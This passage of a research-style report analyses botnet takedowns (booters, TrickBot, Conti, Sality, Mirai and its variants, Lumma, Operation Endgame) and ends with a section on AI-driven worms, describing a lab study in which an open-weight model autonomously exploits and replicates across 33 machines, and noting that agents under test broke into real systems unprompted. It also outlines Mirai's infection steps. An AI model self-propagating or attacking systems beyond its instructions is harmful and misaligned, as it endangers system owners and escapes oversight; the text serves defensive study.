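The booter market is the only one where researchers have measured what happens when defenders disrupt this work. Many booters resell attacks from a few larger ones, and one provider told Collier and colleagues that 70 percent of its attack capacity came from other sites. Some of the same researchers had earlier studied police action against booters. They found the market especially vulnerable to measures aimed at its server managers, since persuading even a few to quit can disrupt many sites. The FBI also had a significant effect when it advised the administrators of Hack Forums, a large forum, to ban discussion of booters.

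#### Arrests

The evidence on arrests is mixed. Collier and colleagues argued that arresting leaders does little, because deputies and competitors are ready to take over, and that crackdowns can unite a criminal community. Several cases support their argument. After authorities took down Dyre, a botnet that stole bank logins, in 2015, its remaining members moved to TrickBot. Two operations against TrickBot's servers in 2020 and prosecutions in 2021 did significant damage, according to CyberScoop's *TrickBot malware suddenly got quiet, researchers say, but it's hardly the end*, but its leaders moved to Conti. The ransomware group LockBit also kept some of its affiliates after a police operation against it. *Inside LockBit* (2025) identified at least seven in a leaked database from the revived service, though only by matching similar user names.

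Cyjax drew the opposite conclusion from the TrickBot chats. It judged that the managers were the group's weakest point, because they controlled the money and had no obvious successors. On 21 February 2022 a team leader wrote that the boss had disappeared, that there was no money for salaries, and that staff might hear about new work in two or three months.

Both conclusions can be right, because losing a manager can stop one organisation while the rest of its staff find work in another. An arrest therefore does the most harm to a botnet that depends on one person, as Kelihos did on Pyotr Levashov.

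#### Leaks and distrust

Leaks can damage a group by making its members suspicious of one another. Conti fired many employees as a precaution after internal security breaches. Krebs on Security reported that everyone at Conti had to choose a new nickname and password when police took over Emotet in January 2021. Such precautions take time, but nobody has measured how much.

TrickBot's payroll crisis began before the big leaks of 2022, so they did not cause it. The team leader's message did blame "many leaks", and an angry affiliate had published Conti's training materials in August 2021. By May 2022 Conti had shut down its servers for negotiating with victims and publishing stolen data. The security firm AdvIntel, cited in Tech Newsday's *Conti ransomware brand is dead, but gang restructures* (2022), believed that Conti had received almost no ransoms since announcing its support for Russia.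 The announcement, the leaks and better detection of Conti's malware all came at about the same time, so their effects can't be separated. According to AdvIntel, the members carried on under several smaller brands. Cyjax saw a possible link to Black Basta, a ransomware brand that appeared in April 2022 and whose own chats leaked in 2025.

#### Sanctions and naming

In May 2022 the US State Department offered a $10 million reward for information on Conti's members. In February 2023 the United States and Britain named and sanctioned seven members of the TrickBot group. Sanctions can reduce a group's income by making it illegal for victims to pay or for exchanges to handle the money. Gray and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the ransoms they traced came through the American exchange Gemini and one unidentified source, so pressure on a few companies could affect most payments. But they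 did not measure the effect of the sanctions, and Conti had stopped using its name months before they were imposed.

Identifying people is also difficult when they know each other only by nicknames. According to Nisos' *Trickbot in Light of Trickleaks Data* (2023), US officials identified Bentley as Vitaly Kovalev based on use of the nickname in 2009 and 2010. But WIRED's *Unmasking Trickbot, One of the World's Top Cybercrime Gangs* linked the Bentley of the chats to a different man, Galochkin. Two people may have used the name, or one of the identifications may be wrong.

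#### Operators out of reach

Governments use rewards and sanctions partly because they cannot arrest the suspects. Russia's constitution bars the extradition of its citizens, so foreign police usually have to wait for a suspect to travel. Russian police could act themselves, and Conti's several physical offices would make it easier to raid than a group that exists only online. In early 2022 Russia arrested 14 members of REvil, a rival ransomware group, which some observers took as a sign that its tolerance of such groups was ending. Check Point Research thought this unlikely once the war in Ukraine had begun.

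WIRED's investigation found links between the TrickBot group and the Russian government. The person who leaked the TrickBot chats claimed to have evidence of cooperation with the FSB, Russia's security service. Such ties would explain the lack of arrests, but a government can also leave criminals alone simply because their victims are abroad.

### A botnet that needed little work

Sality's operator apparently ran a botnet for 23 years without anything like Conti's staff. CrowdStrike attributed both Sality networks to a single criminal and described the costs as minimal. The virus spread by itself, the bots maintained their own peer lists, and the payload that diverted cryptocurrency payments needed little attention once installed.

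The operator still did some work, such as writing payloads and keeping their download addresses online. In September 2023, possibly because of a personal dispute, the operator attacked a Russian cryptocurrency exchange with a program compiled seconds before its release. But the work was occasional, and daily maintenance was unnecessary.

CrowdStrike estimated that the coins were worth $150,000 or more when they were stolen. If the operator had kept them all, they would have been worth about $1.35 million at their peak in January 2025. Even that is far less than Conti's $77.9 million in about two years. Conti extorted large companies, so the two businesses were very different, but the comparison suggests that labour mainly brought in income rather than keeping machines infected. Labour also made Conti easier to break up, because its staff stopped working when the money or the managers disappeared,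 whereas Sality had no staff.

But the operator never fixed Sality's protocol, and its old weaknesses eventually let defenders break up the network.

### What malware cannot do for itself

Scripted malware can make repairs that its author planned for, as Sality did when its bots found new peers, but it cannot recover from an unexpected loss. README reported that Conti rebuilt its infrastructure after US Cyber Command destroyed it in autumn 2020. Rebuilding it required people who could work out what was missing, rent new servers and reconnect the parts.

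Adapting malware depends even more on people. A polymorphic engine cannot detect when scanners start recognising its output. Conti's testers checked for this several times a day and asked for a newly disguised version when they needed one.

Malware can steal money without supervision, as Sality's clipboard program did, but someone has to spend it on servers or turn it into cash. Sality cost little to run, so the money mattered mainly because it gave the operator a reason to continue.

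Scripted malware can keep running without anyone motivated to maintain it. Conficker went on spreading for years after its author had lost interest, and arrests, sanctions or unpaid wages would not have stopped it. But the malware itself did not look for a workaround when defenders blocked its domains. People who want a botnet back will look for another way to run it, as Emotet's operators did, though they can also get bored and quit. Collier and colleagues thought that criminals had left much of the routine work unautomated because they lacked the skill. AI agents able to do that work could make botnets less dependent on people who may quit.

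## After the source code is published: Mirai and its variants

A botnet can also continue after its author loses interest if the source code is public, because other people can carry on the work. The best-documented case is Mirai, the botnet of cameras and routers that competed with Hajime. Its author published the code in September 2016, two months after the first infections. In March 2026 police were still seizing the servers of botnets derived from it.

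### How Mirai worked

Mirai spread by logging in to devices that still had their factory password. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, described the process, relying on the published code:

1. An infected device sent connection requests to random internet addresses, looking for Telnet, an old service for logging in to a machine remotely. It skipped a built-in list of addresses, including some that belonged to the US Department of Defense.
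2. When a device answered, the bot tried ten pairs of user names and passwords, chosen at random from a list of 62. Many were factory settings for particular cameras, video recorders and routers.
3. If a pair worked, the bot sent it to a report server along with the device's address.
4. A separate program, the loader, logged in, checked what kind of system it was on and installed a matching copy of Mirai.
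5. The new bot deleted its own file, disguised its name, and shut down rival malware and the services through which other worms could get in. It then began scanning and waited for orders to attack.

If a bot picked its ten pairs evenly and without repeats, a device with one of the 62 passwords had a 16 percent chance (10/62) of being infected on a single visit. But bots kept coming back, and after ten visits the chance would have reached 83 percent.

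Restarting a device removed Mirai, because no file remained on it, but the password stayed the same. Suppose 250,000 bots each tried five addresses a second, the slowest rate at which the researchers counted a device as scanning. Together they would have reached any given address about every 53 minutes and reinfected a restarted device after five and a half hours on average. Some bots scanned faster, so both times were probably shorter. Owners therefore had to change the password as well, but on some devices it was fixed.

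### Measuring the first botnets

Antonakakis and colleagues tracked Mirai until the end of February 2017, mainly with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses that records whatever arrives. Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because its scanner, as a shortcut, put the target's address in a packet field that normally holds a random number. Of the 370 billion packets the telescope received, 116.2 billion matched this pattern, whereas only about 86 packets would have matched by chance.

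The probes came from 55.4 million addresses, far more than the number of infected devices. To avoid most of this inflation, which had also affected the Torpig counts, the researchers counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour. They also collected 1,028 samples of the malware, and one of the companies involved ran a program that posed as a bot and recorded the operators' commands.

The outbreak began on 1 August 2016 with a two-hour scan from a single address at a hosting company. About 40 minutes after the scan ended, 834 devices started scanning within one minute. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and about 64,500 after 20 hours. The study gives an early doubling time of 75 minutes, slower than Code Red or Blaster. The botnet can't have kept up even that pace for the whole first day, because it would have grown from 11,000 to 64,500 devices in a little over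 three hours. The researchers suggested that slow devices, wrong password guesses or an overloaded loader could have slowed its spread.

The number of infected devices stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for much of September, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to about 100,000 by late February. The largest attacks came early:

- **Krebs on Security (21 September).** The security journalist Brian Krebs's website received 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average for earlier attacks on the site. Of a sample of attacking addresses, 96 percent were also scanning with Mirai's pattern.
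- **Dyn (21 October).** Attacks on this company, which ran part of the domain name system, disrupted Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and other large sites. The attackers also targeted Sony's PlayStation network, so Dyn may have been hit only because it ran name servers for PlayStation.
- **Lonestar Cell (from 31 October).** Operators ordered 616 attacks on this Liberian phone company, more than on any other target.

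### One program, many operators

On 30 September 2016, when the original botnet was already shrinking, the author posted Mirai's source code on Hack Forums. Softpedia's *Mirai botnet comprised of over 120,000 IoT devices per day* reported that publishing the code would let others build their own botnets and help the author cover his tracks.

Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. They could not prove that each group had a different operator, but some operators were clearly rivals, since 47 of the 484 command server addresses were themselves targets of Mirai attacks. To compare sizes, the researchers counted how often customers of one large American internet provider looked up each group's domain names:

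| Group | Most lookups in a day | Known activity |
|---|---:|---|
| 6 | 61,440 | Attack on Dyn |
| 1 | 58,335 | The original botnet; attack on Krebs |
| 2 | 36,378 | Attacks on Lonestar Cell |
| 13 | 9,657 | None identified |
| 7 | 9,467 | Searched for a flaw in home routers |

These figures give only a rough idea of size, because one American provider sees little of a botnet concentrated in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. They do show when each group was active. The original botnet led in late September and early October but had fallen behind groups 2 and 6 by mid-October.

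The new operators changed the code. From November to February the researchers found 48 new password lists. One version removed the Defense Department from the list of addresses to avoid, and another briefly used a domain generation algorithm like Conficker's. But changing the code did not guarantee success. Group 23 added passwords quickly and still ranked 19th of the 33 by lookups, while group 6, which had the most lookups, showed no sign of changing its malware.

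The most important change allowed some variants to infect devices without a password. On 26 November, they began to exploit a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. The number of infected devices rose to its peak, and many customers of Deutsche Telekom, the largest German provider, lost their connections. Within about two weeks, the European networks that had joined the list of most infected networks had fallen in the ranking, probably because providers had patched their routers.

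### Arrests that did not end the family

Krebs named Mirai's author in January 2017, and British police arrested the suspected Deutsche Telekom attacker the following month. That December three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, pleaded guilty to creating the original botnet. They later received probation and community service after helping the FBI with other cases. By then their botnet had long since lost ground to copies run by other people, so the convictions had little effect on those operators.

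Others kept developing the code. *Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) analysed more than 32,000 samples and reported that malware authors were continually adding new exploits and types of attack. Later, *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* used 7,500 decoy devices, which received 300 million attempted break-ins. It found that particular strains were closely tied to particular networks, and that malware authors adopted their competitors' methods over time. An author could therefore benefit from a rival's improvement without any contact with the rival.

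### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and was launching record attacks by mid-2025. Cloudflare, which protects websites from such attacks, estimated that Aisuru had between one and four million devices in the third quarter of 2025. In October, Aisuru's operators or others used it to start Kimwolf, a variant that could reach devices behind home routers, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

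Mirai could infect only devices that accepted connections from the internet. Particle.news' *U.S., Canada and Germany Disrupt Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad Botnets* explained that Kimwolf got around this through residential proxy networks. These services, such as SocksEscort, sell the use of home connections, often through software on a device in the home, such as a cheap Android TV box. If the service doesn't prevent it, a customer can direct traffic to another device in the same home instead of to a website. The router would not normally block this traffic, because the connection starts inside the network.

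In November 2025 Aisuru and Kimwolf launched a 35-second attack that reached 31.4 terabits per second, according to The Hacker News (2026). This was about 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs. The botnet was larger than Mirai, but each device also had to send more traffic. If all of Mirai's 200,000 to 300,000 devices took part in the Krebs attack, each sent two to three megabits per second. The same calculation for the 2025 attack, using Cloudflare's estimate of one to four million devices, gives 8 to 31 megabits per second. A second campaign, which began on 19 December, averaged four terabits per second.

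On 2 January 2026 the security company Synthient disclosed the weakness Kimwolf was using. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat but that several other botnets then copied its method. One of them may have been JackSkid, which also infected devices on home networks.

On 19 March American authorities seized domains and servers belonging to the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets, while Canadian and German police acted against the people suspected of running them. The Justice Department's total of over three million devices covers all four botnets, but the size of Kimwolf alone is less certain. Clubic's *Kimwolf* (2026) put it at about two million, while Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) put it at more than one million.

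Ontario police searched the Ottawa home of Jacob Butler, 23, on the same day and arrested him on 20 May. KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster 'Dort' Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) reported that he faced hacking charges in both countries and up to ten years in an American prison if extradited and convicted. Sources had told the site in March that the other main suspect was a 15-year-old living in Germany. Prosecutors also seized domain names from 45 services that sold attacks, at least one of which had worked with Kimwolf.

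### What has happened since March 2026

The evidence on whether the operation reduced attacks is mixed. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that attacks were becoming fewer but more intense, and that police action had some effect. But *DDoS attacks hit record scale as 1 Tbps+ campaigns become more common* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Cloudflare's busiest month of the first half of 2026 was April, right after the takedown. The headline of *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками*, published in June by the Russian news site CNews (2026), states that the takedown had not improved the situation in Russia. The article appears to come from StormWall, a company that sells protection against attacks.

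Netscout, another company in this business, found that attacks above one terabit per second or one billion packets per second rose by 1,286 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Much of the growth came from operators associated with Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and their successors, according to Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026). But Aisuru was still growing in the first half of 2025, and the 2026 figure includes 11 weeks before the takedown, so most of the increase could have come before the police acted.

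Cloudflare's counts may show a decline in very large attacks. *Терабит в секунду — это уже норма* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare recorded more than 930 extremely powerful attacks in the first half of 2026, or about five a day. The average was 14 a day in the third quarter of 2025, although the two counts may use different thresholds. The April peak is hard to attribute to the same botnets because it covers all the attack traffic Cloudflare saw. The operation probably reduced the four botnets' attacks for a time, but their successors have kept very large attacks common.

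### What publication changes for defenders

When one group controls the code, arresting its members may stop the botnet, as Levashov's arrest helped stop Kelihos. After the code is published, each new operator has separate servers, and police have to start a new investigation for each one. Nobody can recall the published copies, and the same is true of an AI model's published weights.

Seizing one operator's servers can also help rival operators. The devices remain vulnerable, so a competing botnet may be able to infect them after a restart, as with Hajime. If rivals take over all of them, the total number of infected devices will eventually be the same as before. The takedown still helps in the meantime, and it removes an operator who may have been better than the rest at using the devices.

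Publication has one benefit for defenders, since variants often inherit the original's mistakes. Antonakakis and colleagues recognised the probes of many botnets by the same pattern, and identified malware samples by text from the published program. The later study used a flaw in Mirai's random number generator to learn about infections around the world. An operator who understood the code could fix such mistakes, but many did not.

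### Reducing the number of vulnerable devices

The only lasting remedy is to secure the devices, because no botnet operator can use a device once it is repaired. Internet providers have the clearest record of doing this. Deutsche Telekom could patch its customers' routers remotely, although Mirai had broken into the remote management system. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5 percent on Telefónica's network in Colombia and by 90 percent on VNPT's network in Vietnam. Antonakakis and colleagues thought these providers had probably taken action, but did not know what they had done. Across all networks, the number of infected devices fell by about 233,000, while a few networks gained about 10,500 in total.

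After the Dyn attack, the Chinese company Xiongmai, which made parts for many of the infected cameras, said it would recall some products sold in the United States. A recall like this probably has little effect. Xiongmai's parts were inside cameras sold under other brands, so many owners would not have known that the recall applied to them, and owners had little reason to return a camera that still worked.

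Laws against shared factory passwords apply to new devices:

- **California (January 2020).** Devices that people can log in to over the internet must have a unique password or make the user choose one before first use.
- **United Kingdom (April 2024).** Manufacturers may not use a universal default password. They must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates.
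- **European Union (December 2027).** The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to ship products in a secure state and fix flaws during a support period.

There is little direct evidence of how these laws have affected botnets. Aisuru and Kimwolf grew after the California and British rules took effect, but they might have grown larger without the rules. Many of the infected devices were probably older than the laws or in countries without them. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5 percent of Mirai's infections in September 2016, and manufacturers may keep selling unsafe models there.

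Even a perfect law would take years to work. If every new device were safe and owners replaced one in seven old ones each year (a rate assumed for illustration), the number of vulnerable devices would take about four and a half years to halve. Password rules also cannot stop malware that uses software flaws, as Mirai's variants did within two months of the code's release. Fixing those flaws requires automatic updates for as long as people use the device, and manufacturers often stop providing them much sooner.

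## How long takedowns last

In November 2008, internet companies disconnected McColo, a hosting company whose customers ran command servers for several spam botnets. Worldwide spam fell by about two thirds, then climbed back to its old level as the botnets moved to other hosts.

How long a takedown appears to last also depends on the measure. Defenders can time how long the botnet stays inactive, which is the simplest measure, or count the machines that the operator can still reach. Neither measure shows whether customers gave up or moved to a rival, or whether the operators started again under another name. After the 2011 takedown of Kelihos, for example, its operator had a larger network within six months.

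Takedown organisers often aim for less than a permanent shutdown. When Microsoft acted against Lumma, a password-stealing program, in 2025, its stated aim was to slow criminals down and cut their income, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft raises posse to target dangerous Lumma malware*. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a study of websites that sell DDoS attacks, argues for making sure that "the market never feels stable again". These are reasonable aims, but it is hard to tell whether anyone has achieved them, because nobody can count the attacks that were prevented.

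### How much past takedowns missed

In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) measured how much of a botnet's command channel a takedown had left in place. They started with the domain names in the court order and used an internet provider's records to find the servers behind them. Then they looked for other names that had pointed to the same servers in the week before the takedown. Some of these names belonged to innocent websites, so the researchers picked out the ones that known malware contacted and the ones with a bad reputation.

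To judge a takedown, they divided the daily lookups of each group of names by the daily lookups of the names the defenders had targeted. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the defenders missed a lot:

| Takedown | Names that known malware contacted | Names with a bad reputation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| One Zeus botnet, March 2012 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 |

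The domain 3322.org had many subdomains, including the command addresses of the Nitol botnet. Microsoft took control of the whole domain and redirected the subdomains it considered malicious. The malicious subdomains it missed kept working, and the operation made their lookups more reliable.

These ratios cover only the two weeks around each takedown, so they show how complete it was, but not how long it lasted. Nadji and colleagues judged the Kelihos takedown largely a success, but new versions appeared soon afterwards. Some Kelihos samples had a peer-to-peer backup channel, which may have helped the botnet return.

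Nadji and colleagues also tested malware from 45 botnets that were active in April 2013 by running it with its usual servers blocked. Only three botnets fell back on generated domain names or a peer-to-peer network. Another 17 had a fixed list of spare names, and 25 had no backup. The researchers concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of the 45 by blocking domain names alone, though nobody tested this with real takedowns.

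### Measuring attacks for hire

Booters are easier to study than most botnets because there are many of them and outsiders can count their attacks. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) counted attacks each week from June 2016 to April 2019 with decoy machines that attackers tried to use to amplify their traffic.

Attacks were growing anyway and rose and fell with school holidays, so comparing the weeks before and after a police operation would be misleading. The researchers instead fitted a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than independent random events would. In simplified form, the model is:

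ln(expected attacks in week t) = a + bt + s + dD

Here a is the starting level, b is the weekly growth and s adjusts for the time of year. D is 1 during the weeks when an event seems to have had an effect and 0 otherwise, and d measures the size of that effect. For an FBI operation in December 2018, d was −0.393. Since e^(−0.393) is about 0.68, there were about 32 percent fewer attacks than the model predicts without the operation.

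The model found five significant drops, shown below. The last column multiplies the size of each drop by its length, which gives the number of normal weeks' worth of attacks that did not happen:

| Event | Fewer attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| One of Mirai's authors sentenced again, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
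| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |

Collier and colleagues called the FBI operation the most effective, but by this measure closing a section of a forum prevented more attacks. Webstresser was the largest booter of its time, yet attacks recovered within weeks of its closure. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the Webstresser operation, more than doubled for a month, presumably in revenge.

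The causes are less certain than the drops, because the researchers identified the drops first and then matched them to events in the news. Their timeline marks 12 such events in the period they modelled, and most did not coincide with a significant drop. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which examined traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, also found only a temporary reduction after the FBI operation, and that reduction was smaller.

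#### The larger operation of 2022

On 14 December 2022 police seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 they seized the domains of 11 more, nine of which had come back after the first seizure. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues studied both waves in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). Some of them had helped the police monitor and rank the sites, but their results were not favorable to the operation.

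Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Police had mostly chosen second-wave operators who had already shown they would come back, so the higher return rate is not evidence that takedowns were becoming less effective.

The returning sites received about 5,000 visits a day, compared with 20,000 to 25,000 for the original sites. Some customers did not notice the seizures, and months later one account was still sending automatic orders for three-hour attacks.

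The number of attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent after the first wave but recovered within about six weeks, and the second wave had no clear effect. Even the first drop may be partly a coincidence, because attacks often fall around Christmas. The operation permanently closed almost half of the seized sites, and the rest lost most of their visitors, but it barely changed the number of attacks after January. Vu and colleagues suggested that new booters had taken over the business or that customers had found other services. The two largest booters, which claimed over half of all attacks, survived both waves.

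Police have continued the campaign. The Hacker News (2026) reported the seizure of 53 more domains in April 2026.

### TrickBot in 2020

TrickBot, the botnet that later brought Emotet back, survived two operations against it in the autumn of 2020. On 22 September, its bots received a false settings file that gave their own machine as the address of the command server, so bots that accepted the file received no orders. Press reports attributed this operation to the US military's Cyber Command.

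On 12 October Microsoft announced that a court in Virginia had allowed it and its partners to have TrickBot's servers disabled. Microsoft wanted to protect the US election on 3 November from ransomware. It identified 69 servers and disabled 62 of them within a week. Most of the others were infected household devices, which are harder to shut down. TrickBot's operators added 59 new servers in the same week, and Microsoft had all but one of those disabled too, bringing the total to 120 of 128 servers, or 94 percent. But the operators were replacing servers almost as fast as Microsoft removed them, so Microsoft had to keep removing new ones to maintain that result.

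No ransomware attack disrupted the election. But in late October the US government warned hospitals of an imminent wave of Ryuk ransomware, which criminals were spreading through both TrickBot and BazarLoader, another program from the same group. TrickBot recovered in about four weeks and stayed in use for more than a year, until its managers ran out of money and moved on.

### Lumma and its quick recovery

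Lumma's developers rented the malware to other criminals, who used it to steal passwords and files. In May 2025 Microsoft, the US Justice Department and several police forces acted against it. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer*, the company obtained a court order covering about 2,300 domains, and the Justice Department seized the central command structure. Microsoft had found more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the previous two months.

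Trend Micro's *Back to Business* summarises a different account, which Lumma's main developer posted on a criminal forum on 24 May. The developer wrote that police could not seize the server because it was in a country beyond their reach, so they had broken in through its remote management system and erased all its disks twice, including the backups. They had also replaced the customers' login page with one that collected visitors' internet addresses and tried to use their webcams. The developer said the team had restored the server and closed the security hole.

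Not all of this has been confirmed, but it is consistent with Lumma's quick recovery. SecurityWeek reported that Trend Micro saw hundreds of new command addresses within weeks. The number of Trend Micro customer accounts targeted by Lumma fell only slightly in May and was back to its usual level by July. Lumma also moved most of its domains from Cloudflare, which had hidden where Lumma's servers were, to other providers, including some in Russia.

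Lumma could recover quickly because its customers did not need the old infected machines. A password stealer does most of its damage soon after it arrives, so its customers constantly look for new victims. If they infected 394,000 computers every two months, they would lose at most two months' work when those computers were disconnected. Emotet's operators sold access to machines they already held, so they lost much more when those machines were disconnected.

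That autumn, someone published the identities of people alleged to be Lumma's core members. Trend Micro reported that activity then fell markedly and many customers moved to two rival programs, Vidar and StealC. By its counts, the leak hurt Lumma more than the police operation had. But this drop was also brief, and activity rose again from the week of 20 October. CyberInsider later cited Bitdefender data showing that Lumma was spreading around the world again.

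### Operation Endgame

European police run Operation Endgame as a continuing campaign of takedowns against the programs that ransomware groups use to get into networks. The first round, in May 2024, hit six malware families, took down more than 100 servers and led to four arrests in Armenia and Ukraine.

Researchers later saw Bumblebee, SmokeLoader and SystemBC, three of the six targeted malware families, in use again. Bumblebee reappeared in October 2024, almost five months after the operation, and SystemBC still had about 1,500 infected machines on an average day in 2025. TrickBot's group had largely abandoned it by the time of the operation. IcedID and Pikabot have mostly disappeared under their own names, although researchers think IcedID's developers had already moved to a newer program, Latrodectus.

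In April 2025 police detained or questioned customers of a service that sold access through SmokeLoader, after finding them in its seized customer database. In May 2025 they took down about 300 servers and issued arrest warrants for 20 people. Three of the seven malware families targeted that May (Bumblebee, TrickBot and Qakbot) had been through an earlier takedown. DanaBot, another of the seven, returned with a new version that November.

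A third round of Endgame in November 2025 disabled more than 1,000 servers used to run Rhadamanthys and two other programs, and Greek police arrested the main suspect behind one of the programs. In 2026 the campaign moved on to the hacked websites that spread SocGholish and Gootloader. Nobody has published a study of Endgame like the booter studies, so its total effect on ransomware is unknown.

### Twelve takedowns compared

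| Takedown | Method | Arrests | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, April 2011 | Replaced servers, told bots to exit | No | None reported |
| Kelihos, September 2011 | Redirected bots to a sinkhole | No | Within six months |
| GameOver Zeus, May 2014 | Poisoned peer lists, blocked domains | No | About six weeks, as a smaller variant |
| Kelihos, April 2017 | Poisoned peer lists | Yes, its operator | None reported |
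| TrickBot, October 2020 | Disabled servers | Not then; two developers in 2021 | About four weeks |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Seized servers, removed malware | Disputed | Almost ten months |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | Seized servers, removed malware | No | Under four months |
| Bumblebee (Endgame), May 2024 | Seized servers and domains | Four, across six families | Almost five months |
| Lumma, May 2025 | Seized domains, erased server | No | Weeks |
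| DanaBot (Endgame), May 2025 | Seized servers | No, but charges | About six months |
| Four device botnets, March 2026 | Seized servers and domains | One main suspect, in May | Successors active within months |
| Sality, August 2026 | Poisoned peer lists | No | None reported by autumn 2026 |

The two cases from 2026 are too recent to judge. Three months after their takedowns, TrickBot, Lumma and GameOver Zeus had returned, but Qakbot, Bumblebee, DanaBot and Emotet had not. In October 2021 the Emotet takedown still looked like a lasting success.

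After eight of the ten older takedowns, the malware or a close variant was back in use within ten months. This is not the return rate for takedowns in general, because the ten are the best-documented cases and a botnet gets more attention when it returns than when it stays down. *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says* (Lemos, 2013), for example, named Kelihos, Citadel and Zeus, which had all come back, but did not compare them with the takedowns that had worked. Well-known botnets are also probably harder to shut down than the 42 simple ones that Nadji and colleagues found.

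Takedowns could also look more successful than they were when operators return with a new program under a new name, as IcedID's developers did, because this may not count as a return. It can be hard to tell a return from ordinary fluctuations in activity. Recorded Future's *H1 2025 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* noted a resurgence of Sality in the first half of 2025, more than a year before the takedown. If defenders had acted in 2024, people would probably have blamed the resurgence on an incomplete operation.

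### Why some takedowns last

One explanation for why some takedowns last longer than others is how complete they are. TrickBot's operators could rent new servers during the operation and Lumma's kept their hardware, and both were back within weeks. Emotet and Qakbot lost control of nearly all their bots and took months to return. But GameOver Zeus was back in about six weeks after an equally thorough operation. Since Emotet, Qakbot and GameOver Zeus all returned, completeness seems to affect how long malware is gone more than whether it comes back.

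There is better evidence that arrests make takedowns last, though it comes mostly from one botnet. New versions of Kelihos followed the takedowns of 2011 and 2012, but not the one in 2017, when police also arrested Pyotr Levashov. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the table. However, Levashov ran Kelihos himself, while the four arrests in Endgame's first round may not have included any of Bumblebee's developers, and Bumblebee came back. Arrests are not always necessary either, since nobody was arrested over Coreflood and it stayed down.

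The third explanation is that the operator could not repair the botnet's design. This accounts for why an old network stays offline, but the operator can still build a new one, as happened with Kelihos, GameOver Zeus and Emotet.

Sality will be a better test, because its operator could not easily update the virus and earned little from it. If Sality is still quiet in the summer of 2027, its takedown will have lasted longer than Emotet's, which held for ten months. Even then, it would be hard to know whether the operator was unable to rebuild it or had lost interest.

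## What AI-driven worms and uncontrolled agents have done so far

Most botnets that recovered from a takedown did so because people rebuilt them. An AI agent, a language model that can run commands and choose its next step from the results, might be able to rebuild one itself. Researchers have tested parts of this ability in closed laboratories by telling models to attack deliberately weak machines. Agents under test have also broken into real systems that nobody had told them to attack. The laboratory tests are better evidence of what models can do, while these accidents are better evidence of what they do without instructions to attack.

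### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine it finds. Older worms such as Conficker carried a few fixed attacks, so patches and better passwords could stop them. The new worm used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, that was small enough to run on a single GPU. The malware that used Gemini to generate code depended on Google's servers, but this worm could run its model on machines it had taken over.

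The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They had planted at least one security flaw in each machine. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, and the worm operated without human help. On average it gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. The copies made further copies, reaching about five generations on average and seven in two of the runs.

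The paper reports that the worm took over 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70 percent. The higher figure comes from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of flaws the worm correctly identified. The Hacker News (2026) more accurately described the share as about three quarters of the machines the worm had actively targeted.

Most individual attacks failed. Across all 15 runs, the attempts went as follows:

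| Stage reached | Attempts | Share of all attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Started | 954 | 100% |
| Found the right flaw | 785 | 82% |
| Gained administrator access | 346 | 36% |
| Started a working copy | 306 | 32% |

The model usually identified the flaw in a machine but often made mistakes in the code it wrote to exploit it. Repeated attempts made up for these mistakes. Each run had about 64 attempts for 33 machines, and when one copy of the worm failed against a difficult machine, another could try a different approach.

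The worm spread slowly compared with Code Red, which initially doubled about every 23 minutes. It infected a new machine about every eight hours on average, and its growth was roughly linear at first instead of exponential. More copies should have meant faster growth, so something was probably limiting its spread. Perhaps the remaining machines were harder to infect.

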